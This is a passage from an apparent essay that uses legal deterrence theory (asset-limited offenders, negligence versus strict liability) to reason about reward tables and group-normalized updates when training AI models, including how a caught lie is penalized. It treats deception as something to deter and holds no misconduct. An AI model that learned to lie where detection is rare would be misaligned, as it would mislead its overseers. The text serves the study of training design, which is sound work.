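The analogy can also suggest a useless remedy. When an offender has too few assets, a larger stake improves deterrence. A designer who treats the limit from group normalization as a similar shortage might therefore lower the minimum reward, but this would not change the advantage of a lone caught lie.

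Some of the law's finer results depend on the details of the legal rules. Shavell found that negligence deters people with few assets better than strict liability does. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan show that this advantage can disappear if careless injurers don't have to pay for accidents that would have happened anyway. In the earlier example, a $3,000 precaution halves a 10 per cent risk. A careless injurer would then be liable for only half of the accidents, and would need more than $60,000 in assets to find the precaution worthwhile, the same as under strict liability. A designer has little reason to expect such a result to carry over to training.

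The two cases are compatible because they concern different parts of the training program. The legal theory is a good guide to the reward table but a poor one to the update. A designer can use the deterrence condition to look for faults in a set of rewards, but has to compute the average advantages and then run the training to find out whether the remaining designs work.
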